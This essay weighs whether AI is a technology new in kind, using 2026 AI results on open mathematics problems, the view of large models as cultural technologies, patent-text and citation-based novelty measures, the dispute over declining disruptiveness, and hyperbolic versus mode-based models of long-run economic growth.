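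Mathematics gives some of the clearest current evidence about AI, because mathematicians broadly agree on which problems are open and can check a proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

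Three other accounts describe how people ran the AI systems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), explains how OpenAI prompted its model in October. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* ("Nobody wants mathematics' most famous million-dollar prizes"), by the Estonian technology commentator Port, covers OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* is about Left to Solve, a website where members of the public run their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps.

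| Property | Nearest precedent | Evidence from 2026 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without step-by-step direction | Remote Agent, software that ran a NASA spacecraft in a test in 1999 | thezvi reports that most of OpenAI's October solutions came from a single prompt and took about three hours of computing on average | Not absent before; the range of tasks is new |
| Cheap copying | Ordinary software | Port reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours | Old for information, new for much skilled work |
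| Generality | The programmable computer | Tom's Guide reports that people used agents sold for writing software to prove theorems | New for claims about where displaced workers can go, if it extends far enough |
| Doing the work of invention | EQP, a program that proved an open conjecture in 1996 | djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months | New for claims about mathematics; its effect on the economy is still open |

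Of the four properties, acting alone is the weakest sign that a technology is new in kind. Remote Agent received goals instead of detailed commands, worked out its own plan and dealt with simulated faults. But its engineers had to give it a model of that particular spacecraft, whereas OpenAI could give one system thousands of unrelated problems. The two systems differ mostly in how general they are.

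People have also done more of the directing in some famous cases than the table might suggest. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge says in his announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he guided the two of them to the right situation and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish.

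A copied agent can do a second piece of skilled work while the original does the first. Software has cost almost nothing to copy for decades, but copying a textbook does not provide someone to teach the class. Each copy of an agent still costs money to run. Port estimates that the Navier–Stokes computation cost at least ten million dollars. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, so ten million dollars works out to a little over eleven dollars per agent-hour. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000.

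Factories also made tractors by the thousand, and each did the work of many people, but every tractor needed steel, a driver and a place on the production line. Starting another agent takes spare computing power and perhaps a subscription, whereas training another mathematician takes many years. An 18-year-old student built Left to Solve in three nights, and within days it had hundreds of agents and listed 2,616 problems as solved. Many of these were minor questions about number sequences, and some agents had proved a badly translated version of the problem. Even so, agents look different in kind from tractors in how quickly they can increase the supply of a skill.

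Generality bears most directly on Gates's worry about work. A 1950s computer was general because it could run any program, but a person had to write one for each task. Someone can now give an agent a new task in ordinary language. His argument depends on agents also being able to take the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Generality comes in degrees, so it needs a threshold to count as new in kind. That threshold would be the point where machines learn new jobs about as fast as the economy creates them, and nobody knows how close that is. Success at proving theorems and writing software is also weak evidence that agents could learn a job like plumbing.

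Machine invention has a precedent. In 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s. EQP could only search for proofs built from equations of a certain form. The 2026 results range over most of mathematics, and they came far faster than past results. According to djbinder, the 32 problems resolved in six months are more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record was four in a year.

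Most AI results are not counterexamples either. Leech and colleagues classify 21 per cent of OpenAI's results as counterexamples. In djbinder's larger sample, they made up a fifth of AI results, slightly less than the human share over the past decade. The share matters because a counterexample can settle a conjecture without any general argument, so a critic might suspect that AI excels only at finding those.

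djbinder says that the event has no precedent in the history of science, and suggests that the closest analogue is the defeat of professional Go players by the program AlphaGo. Go players could go on competing with one another, but a theorem needs proving only once. This is a good argument about the careers of mathematicians. It doesn't show that economies will grow faster, because for that the inventions have to be useful.

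These results show little sign of that so far. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, three days after OpenAI's release, that he knew of no direct practical implications. He also thinks that progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology, which is plausible but could take decades. thezvi mentions a method of multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. The method is faster in theory, but nobody has yet found a practical case where it is faster. AI research may be a better place to look, since the argument for an intelligence explosion requires AI to be good at inventing better AI, not at number theory.

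### Large models as cultural technologies

Most of these comparisons with machines are irrelevant if Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) are right about AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, through which people use and organise what other people know.

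A market price is their clearest example. Thousands of buyers and sellers each know something about supplies, costs and needs, and the price condenses this knowledge into one number. Much is lost, but people who know none of the details can still use the number. In their account, a language model does something similar with text. During training it estimates which words tend to follow which in an enormous body of human writing, producing an incomplete summary that people can put to new uses. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during training.

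Farrell and colleagues accept that the models combine the features of older technologies in a new way. They also think the effects could be very large, since print and markets were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But they reject the idea that we can learn little about AI from history. Max Weber feared that bureaucracy and markets would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living, and we can ask whether chatbots will do either. Writers and publishers have long fought over who profits from information. And people eventually had to create libel law, peer review and deposit insurance to temper the older technologies.

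The precedents seem very good for questions like these. A newspaper that accuses an AI company of profiting from its articles is in a familiar position, and the model's ability to prove theorems doesn't change that.

The argument is weaker against the claim that AI can invent, because a social technology can also solve problems. A pharmaceutical company is a social technology because it coordinates what thousands of people know, but we can't infer from this whether it will find a new drug. Farrell and colleagues say that large models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, but no card catalogue ever proved a theorem that wasn't already in the library.

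They also expected the models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. An open problem is new in this way because nobody has written down the solution. In November 2026 Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 statement about the limits of efficient computation. Amnon Shashua, an Israeli computer scientist who runs an AI company, said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that Claude's choice of mathematical tools would never have occurred to a human mathematician.

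A defender could answer that the models are still rearranging what people wrote, and there is some evidence for this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be farther apart. The model had therefore drawn on human work. But Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and he introduces the story with the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Arthur also thought that inventors build new technologies from existing parts. Disqualifying a model as an inventor because it rearranges old material would therefore disqualify most human inventors too.

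Farrell and colleagues wrote that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the capacities of an intelligent agent, which they said include acting on a changing world, revising beliefs as evidence accumulates and designing new goals. In March 2025 they thought that all existing systems were very far from this. Agents now try different approaches for hours and correct their own mistakes, so they are much closer, at least in revising beliefs. It is less clear that they are closer to designing new goals, since OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

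In an August 2025 post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various measures, but noted that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of AGI. In May 2026 he and Cosma Shalizi restated their position in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The mathematical results of the following months don't refute this, because a system can do excellent work towards a goal that somebody else gave it. Whether such systems have motives might matter a great deal for keeping control of them, but it matters very little for forecasting wages, since the power loom had no motives and still drove down the pay of handloom weavers.

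## Can newness in kind be measured?

A person can apply the three-part test to one technology at a time, with a particular claim in mind. Nobody could do this for the millions of inventions in a country's patent records, so researchers who want to compare whole periods calculate a novelty score for each invention instead. *Nothing New Under the Sun* (Bavato, 2022) surveyed such scores across the social sciences and found that they generally treat novelty as either rarity or distance. Something is rare if few or no other cases share its features, and distant if its features differ greatly from those of the things around it. An invention can become less rare without becoming less distant. If someone copies a very strange machine, the copy is as different from ordinary machines as the original was, but the design is no longer unique.

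Either way, the researcher has to choose what to compare the thing with, and that choice brings dates into the calculation. One study in Bavato's survey compares songs with the charts of the previous week or year, and another compares video games with the releases of up to seven preceding years. The choice can reverse the result. Beethoven's melodies look unoriginal against the whole classical repertoire but original against the music of his own time. A widely imitated composer will tend to look ordinary in any comparison that includes the imitators.

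Newness in kind is also hard to prove. One earlier example shows that a property isn't new, but failing to find one proves little, because archives are incomplete. In practice, the scores measure whether something is new to a particular set of records.

### Comparing the words of patents

Park and Magee (2016) point out in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that every patent differs in some way from earlier ones. The task is therefore to find the ones that differ most and matter most. Researchers have often counted citations from later patents, with some odd results. The US Patent Office began recording citations consistently in 1947, and by March 2018 Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had only ten recorded citations. A five-year-old's 2002 patent on a method of swinging on a swing had eleven by June 2018, including some from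 patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, give both examples. They compared the wording of patents instead, using the full text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They first weight each term in a patent:

weight = (the term's share of the patent's words) × log(number of earlier patents ÷ (1 + number of earlier patents containing the term))

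Suppose one of 1,000 earlier patents contains a phrase. The natural logarithm is then about 6.2. If, a century later, 50,000 of a million earlier patents contain it, the logarithm is about 3.0, so the phrase counts for about half as much.

Counting only earlier patents matters a great deal. When Nikola Tesla patented an alternating-current motor in 1888, hardly any patent had used the phrase "alternating current", but tens of thousands have used it since. A count over the whole record would make the phrase look commonplace. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare two patents using the weights from the date of the earlier one. The similarity ranges from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions.

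A patent's score is then:

score = (total similarity to patents of the next ten years) ÷ (total similarity to patents of the previous five years)

Here are three invented patents, each with four earlier patents and six later ones to compare it with.

| Invented patent | Total similarity to earlier patents | Total similarity to later patents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a new line of work | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
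| Joins a busy field | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Leads nowhere | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The patent that no later patents resemble is the least like what came before, but it scores no better than the one in the busy field. To score high, a patent must differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Elias Howe's 1846 patent for a sewing machine did both, with no close predecessor in the records and sixteen close successors within five years. Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to judge novelty and impact separately, but this formula combines them.

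To find waves of invention, Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, call the top tenth of all patents breakthroughs, and count these per person. They find three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, brought the telephone and electric light. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strong in plastics and other chemicals, and the third, from 1985 on, in computing, genetics and telecommunications. None of them starts in 1945, and the record begins too late to test whether one started in 1760.

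Subtracting the yearly average removes the effects of changing language and badly scanned text. It would also remove a real change if all patents became more original together. The waves therefore show when unusually many patents stood far above their year's average, but not whether one period was more original overall than another. The third wave also coincides with a sharp rise in patents per person, which alone would produce more breakthroughs.

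The scores agree fairly well with historians' views of which patents were important. Kelly and colleagues compiled about 250 historically significant patents, which on average scored higher than 74 per cent of all patents, compared with 54 per cent when ranked by citations. Most of the advantage over citations comes from comparing patents of different periods. After adjusting for the year, the figures are 78 and 75 per cent. Better methods of comparing text now exist. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that modern language models match people's judgements of which patents are similar much better than traditional word weighting does.

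### New codes and new combinations

Patent examiners also record what they think is new. They label each US patent with codes, chosen from about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. One code, for example, covers testing and measuring with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin.

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used these codes in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* to study patents from 1790 to 2010. In their small example, the first year has two patents, with the codes {A} and {A, B}. The second year has three more, with the codes {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {E}. The second {A, B} adds nothing new, {C, D, E} introduces three new codes, and {E} uses an old code but is a new combination, because no earlier patent had E alone.

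In the first decades of the nineteenth century, almost every patent introduced a new code. New codes kept pace with patents until about 1870, then became much rarer. About 150,000 codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century. Throughout the two centuries, however, roughly 60 per cent of patents have introduced a new combination. On this evidence, inventors have long worked mainly by combining known parts.

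This fits poorly with the waves that Kelly and colleagues found, since new codes become rare just as the telephone and the electric light arrive. Part of the explanation may be that when Patent Office examiners create a code, they also apply it to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in the 1990s can therefore first appear in the 1880s, if somebody patented a crude version of the same thing at that time. This shifts measured novelty into the past, though it is hard to say by how much. The very high rate at the beginning is also partly an illusion, because the first American patentees were registering technologies that already existed but were new to the record.

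In the decades after the Second World War, inventors drew on more distant fields than before. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from the same broad class. About half of the combinations were narrow before 1930. The share fell to about 30 per cent after the war, then began rising around 1970 and was back to about half by the end of the record. Because the change did not last, it gives little support to treating everything after 1945 as one new era. Breadth is also an imperfect sign of a breakthrough. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetic engineering, has 24 codes, and 20 of them come from one class.

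A combination can be new without being surprising. Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2015), in *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, therefore measured how unusual each pair of codes is, using patents from 1836 to 2014. They compare how often two codes occur together with how often they would if chance alone distributed the codes among patents:

z = (actual number of joint appearances − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

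In one of their examples, code A appears in 20 of 41 patents and code B in 16. By chance, they would appear together in about 7.8 patents (20 × 16 ÷ 41), with a standard deviation of 1.6. They appear together in only one, so z is about −4.3, which means the pair is very unusual. Conventional pairs have a positive z.

Kim and colleagues recalculate z each year with all the patents so far. If many inventors later combine A with B, the pair becomes conventional and the first inventor's patent no longer scores as novel. The later score measures how familiar the idea has become, so a test of whether the invention was new in kind needs the score from the patent's own year.

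### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published the best-known attempt to measure a change over time. They analysed 45 million scientific papers from 1945 onward and 3.9 million patents from 1980 onward, and concluded that both had become much less disruptive. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, more than 300 media outlets reported the finding, and it came up in hearings in the US Congress.

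Their measure, the CD index, uses the patents or papers that appear in the five years after the one under study. F is the number that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. Then:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The index is based on the idea that people stop citing older work if a new invention has made it obsolete. In a hypothetical case, six later patents cite only the new patent, two cite both the new patent and its references, and two cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

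If the database loses the new patent's reference list, the two patents that cited both now seem to cite only the new one, and the two that cited only its references drop out. The index becomes 8 ÷ 8, the maximum of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a fault in plotting software had omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this maximum score from the 2023 study's graphs, though its averages included them. Most of these entries had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents, they found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. These entries were more common in earlier years, and excluding the maximum scores almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

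Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, traced the problem with patents to the 2023 study's exclusion of all references to patents from before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites thirteen others, all from between 1958 and 1974, so it had no references in the study's data. With the cut-off, the average index falls from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. When Macher and colleagues restored the older references, it fell only from 0.09 to 0.05, so the cut-off explains 88 per cent of the drop. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. Missing references can also distort comparisons between countries. Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries*, found that adding international citations moves the United States from behind Europe to ahead of it.

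Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, object to the index itself. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists grow, more papers cite any given older work, which raises R. If R rises from 2 to 12 in the invented case, the index falls from 0.4 to 0.2 even though the new patent has displaced just as much. After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues found that the disruptiveness of papers rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015.

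Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered Holst's group using that group's own data and methods. Even without the papers that had no references, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the sample they could check was not research, including editorials, obituaries and several Captain Underpants books. They counted nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some without using citations, and a few that found increases in young fields such as AI. They also found a decline for papers when they used a version of the index that leaves out R, although Petersen and colleagues think that longer reference lists affect that version too.

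Their reply is more convincing for papers than for patents. For patents, they control for entries with no recorded references and still find a large fall. But a patent from 1982 with two recorded references and eight missing ones can also score too high, and that control would not identify it. Macher's group restored the missing references, which is a better remedy, and very little of the fall remained.

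*Nature* published the critique by Holst's group and a reply by Park's on August 12, 2026. The critique's title was milder than in the 2024 version, saying only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. The two sides also disagree about whether the critics properly reconstructed the original data, which are not openly available. *The Economist* concluded that month that the question remains open.

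A real decline in disruptiveness would be compatible with the recent wave of breakthroughs that Kelly and colleagues found. They count breakthroughs per person, whereas the CD index is usually averaged over all patents or papers. That average can fall while breakthroughs become more common if routine work grows faster still. Disruptiveness also differs from newness in kind. If later engineers cited both the first turbojet patent and the older compressor patents it drew on, the turbojet would look less disruptive without being any less new.

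### Unlikeness and importance

All these scores measure an invention's relation to other documents better than its effect on people's lives. Youn and colleagues mention an espresso-making toothbrush as a combination nobody has much use for, yet it would probably be very unlike earlier patents. Pasteurisation and Morse code, by contrast, rank in the bottom fifth on Kelly and colleagues' score. Patents for PVC and Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor both score well, but the scores don't show that only the reactor carries a risk of meltdown.

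The link with financial value is also weak for individual patents. Kelly and colleagues compared patents that the same firm received in the same year and technology class. Patents in the top tenth of their ranking were worth less than half a per cent more than those in the middle, as estimated from the stock market. The link is stronger for the whole economy, where a typical rise in their index of breakthroughs was followed by annual productivity growth 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher over the next decade. But the record contains only three waves, so something else could easily explain the pattern.

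Kim and colleagues found that patents with a conventional core and one unusual addition were the most likely to be among the most cited, so citations do not simply go to the strangest patents. Hyejin Youn, who worked on both studies of patent codes, told INET Oxford, an economics institute, that not every novel idea is great, and that a great idea may need infrastructure that doesn't exist yet.

A forecaster also can't wait for the full score. For a patent filed in December 2026, Kelly's formula needs patents filed as late as 2036. The similarity to earlier patents is available at once, but in the invented table the patent that leads nowhere does best on that half of the score. A one-year window would help somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues found that a score based on it already predicts later citations. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time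 Signals* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the wait by using data from a new combination's first appearance to predict how much later inventors will reuse it. It also cites a 2013 comparison in which measures of later impact were better than measures of initial novelty at identifying the inventions that had shaped a field.

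## Was the Industrial Revolution a break or part of a longer acceleration?

Estimates of the world's total output go back much further than patent records, although the oldest are little more than guesses about population. Output clearly grows far faster now than it did a thousand years ago, but the estimates don't establish how the growth rate rose. It may have stayed low and steady for millennia and then jumped, in which case the Industrial Revolution was a turning point. Or it may have been rising ever since people began to farm, and the Industrial Revolution continued that acceleration.

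### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the first view and applied it to farming as well as industry. He started with 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC, and described them as a series of growth modes. Within a mode the economy grows by roughly the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. These are the figures from the version he preferred:

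| Mode | Time to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's formula lets the growth modes overlap, and the change from farming to industry is so gradual that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020. In a simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, output doubles every 58 years from 1730 and every 15 years from 1903. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, and thought it might only smooth the transition between the modes before and after it.

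Hanson also explained how a whole economy could change pace. Suppose one sector makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. After 75 years the fast sector is only about 3 per cent of the total, so hardly anyone looking at the total would notice it. After 150 years it is nearly as big as all the rest, and from then on the economy grows at the new sector's pace. He tentatively suggested that science was such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

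In his data, the economy doubled about 145 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next mode speeds growth up by the same factor, the economy will double in a little over two weeks. Using the other ratios in his data, he got 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His estimates of when this might start depend on what he assumed the modes have in common. One assumption gave 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

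The two-week figure is much less certain than its narrow range suggests. One of the three ratios behind it compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which isn't economic growth. The simpler version of the model fits the data almost as well, and its range for the next doubling time runs from about 18 days to four years.

For 2020, when the two modes are equal, the preferred version predicts growth midway between their rates, at between 5 and 6 per cent a year. World output actually doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year.

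### Hyperbolic growth

The rival view has no modes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises with the size of the thing that is growing:

growth rate = a × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, and a and B are numbers estimated from the data. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the classic argument for a longer acceleration in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Those that started with more people, such as Eurasia, had better technology by the time European ships reconnected them. This is good evidence that population affects technology over ten thousand years, but it doesn't explain why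 industry began in Britain and not in China or India, where far more people lived.

Ideas can make growth speed up because everyone can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a plough. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example. An economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then gains four units instead of one and goes from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would have only doubled each time.

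Roodman (2020) estimated B for world output since 10,000 BC in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. His preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and his estimates range from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on which observations he includes. Kremer's estimate for population was about twice as high.

Any B above zero has a strange consequence. Under the formula, the quantity 1/y^B falls by the same amount every year, so on some definite date it reaches zero, and y is then infinite. The wait is:

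years left = 1 ÷ (B × g)

where g is today's growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent a year, that is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9, because each takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. The tenth takes seven months and the twentieth takes five days. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 61 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one.

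The formula's prediction of infinite output shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that each gain feeds back into growth at once, however large the economy gets. Wheat still takes months to ripen, and an unfinished factory can't help build the next one. Roodman notes that inventions also take time to spread, that energy is limited, and that people would change how much they invest. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated output shot upwards and then collapsed. A formula that fits economies of past sizes can fail for much larger ones.

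In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were evidently joking about the day, but the curve fitted the data well at the time. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. When the predicted date passed last month, the population was a little over eight billion.

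Roodman's model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and its median date for the explosion is 2047, much sooner than the 61-year calculation suggests. A date 28 years after his last observation, in 2019, corresponds to growth of roughly 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual growth was not much more than half that. So Roodman's curve, like Hanson's, implies much faster growth than the economy has had recently.

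### Can the early data tell them apart?

In both models, growth is slow in 1000 and fast in 1950. They differ over the long period before the Industrial Revolution, when growth should have been gradually speeding up if the hyperbolic model is right. Ben Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence for that period in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for the hyperbolic model.

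Garfinkel's main complaint is that much of the data is little more than guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the smooth curve in a long exchange with Garfinkel, showed how much the apparent acceleration can depend on a single estimate. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times in the ten thousand years before AD 1. By the usual estimates, it rose less than fiftyfold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, and most of the acceleration disappears. Christiano thought an error that large was quite possible, but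 he took it as a reason for more uncertainty, not as evidence for a jump.

The result also depends on how one estimates it. When Garfinkel fitted the formula only to population before 1700, he got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero. He also found that Kremer's theory may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters comes from more recent data.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as Kremer had found, when any value above zero implies accelerating growth and a date at which modelled output becomes infinite. Garfinkel accepted this. The correction is fair, but it doesn't show that growth accelerated smoothly. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from the whole record, including the last two centuries, and a long flat stretch followed by a single jump will also give a positive B. Only the estimate for the years before 1700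 could distinguish smooth acceleration from a single jump, and its range runs from no acceleration to nearly as much as Roodman found.

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition is at least as plausible, partly because farming and industrial societies worked so differently. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, most people were poor and unschooled, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Christiano objected that a sudden transition is less likely when so many things had to change, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that we can see they changed within a few centuries of each other, even if we can't fully explain why, and that one change may have set off the next. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which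 made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that cheap coal then made them worth running. Garfinkel admits that such stories are never entirely satisfying.

### Where the smooth curve misses

Roodman tested his own model for this kind of break. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier observations, ran thousands of simulated histories forward, and checked where real output fell among them. If the model is right, real output should be spread evenly across the simulated range. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were each higher than in over 90 per cent. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

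Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past. He built the model himself, and it allowed for the Industrial Revolution to be explained as ordinary chance, so his result is better evidence for a turning point than the arguments of people who already believed in one. However, he tested only one smooth curve, and another might fit better.

The forecaster Ege Erdil thinks a smooth curve should fail in just this way if history moves in phases. It would underestimate growth when a new phase begins, then overestimate it once growth has settled down, because it projects an acceleration that doesn't come. He points to the nearly constant growth per person in rich countries. In the United States it has averaged about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Population growth there fell from 2.9 per cent to 0.7 per cent a year over the same two centuries, so total growth has probably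 slowed even as the economy became vastly larger. The hyperbolic formula requires growth to speed up as the economy gets larger, at least for the world as a whole.

Erdil relies less on the output figures than on the many other ways industrial societies changed at about the same time, including smaller families, bigger cities and less authoritarian government. He notes that something similar happened when foragers became farmers. He attributes Hanson's odd date of 2020 to the gradual spread of industry, which reached Britain and the Netherlands first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan and other countries, so several fairly quick transitions add up to one slow one in the world total.

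The objection that troubled Erdil most concerned Britain's own growth. By one set of estimates, the British economy grew 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781, and about 2 per cent a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6 per cent, an economy doubles in about 116 years, already far faster than in Hanson's farming mode, so it's hard to say which side of a sharp break it belongs on. Erdil dated the transition from the first half of the seventeenth century to about the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but he conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

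### When English productivity began to grow

A more direct approach than looking at world output is to ask when people in one well-documented country began to produce more from the same resources. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, did this for England from 1250 to 1870.

Wages alone are an unreliable measure of technological progress because they also depend on population. The Black Death killed a large part of the population and left the survivors with more land each, so wages rose even though farming methods had not improved. Wages fell again when the population recovered. A historian who looked only at wages would mistake this for a burst of progress in the fourteenth century followed by a long decline.

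Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how wages respond to population and looked for wage changes that population can't explain. For example, a country's population might halve and its wages rise by 50 per cent. If wages return to their old level when the population does, productivity hasn't changed. If wages are still 20 per cent above their old level once the population has recovered, people have become more productive.

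Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600. They estimate that productivity then grew by 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms that followed the revolution can't have started it, though they may have contributed to later growth.

The growth rates are less certain than the starting date. The first draft estimated growth of 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021). In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 3 per cent a decade until 1760 and 6 per cent from about 1770. All the versions date the start of growth to 1600, but the date of the second acceleration has shifted by about forty years and then back.

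England's productivity growth seems to have sped up twice, about two centuries apart, which counts against treating 1760 as the single turning point. Neither change was dramatic at the time. At the slower rate of 2 per cent a decade, productivity rises by about half in two hundred years, and even the faster rate is only half a per cent a year. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the extra growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production rather than to faster productivity growth. As more people worked in mills and fewer in fields, a growing population was less constrained by the fixed supply of land.

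The English result supports a break in world growth, because the hyperbolic model does not predict three and a half centuries without productivity growth. But the support is limited, because productivity growth of a small fraction of a per cent per decade, roughly what a smooth curve would need in the Middle Ages, would be hard to distinguish from zero. England was also a small country that could borrow ideas from elsewhere, so its productivity could have jumped even if the world's did not.

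On balance, growth probably did change course, but over two or three centuries.

### Forecasters and their curves

A forecast that goes beyond the data depends mostly on the choice of curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe an early case. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how fast coal output was doubling. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

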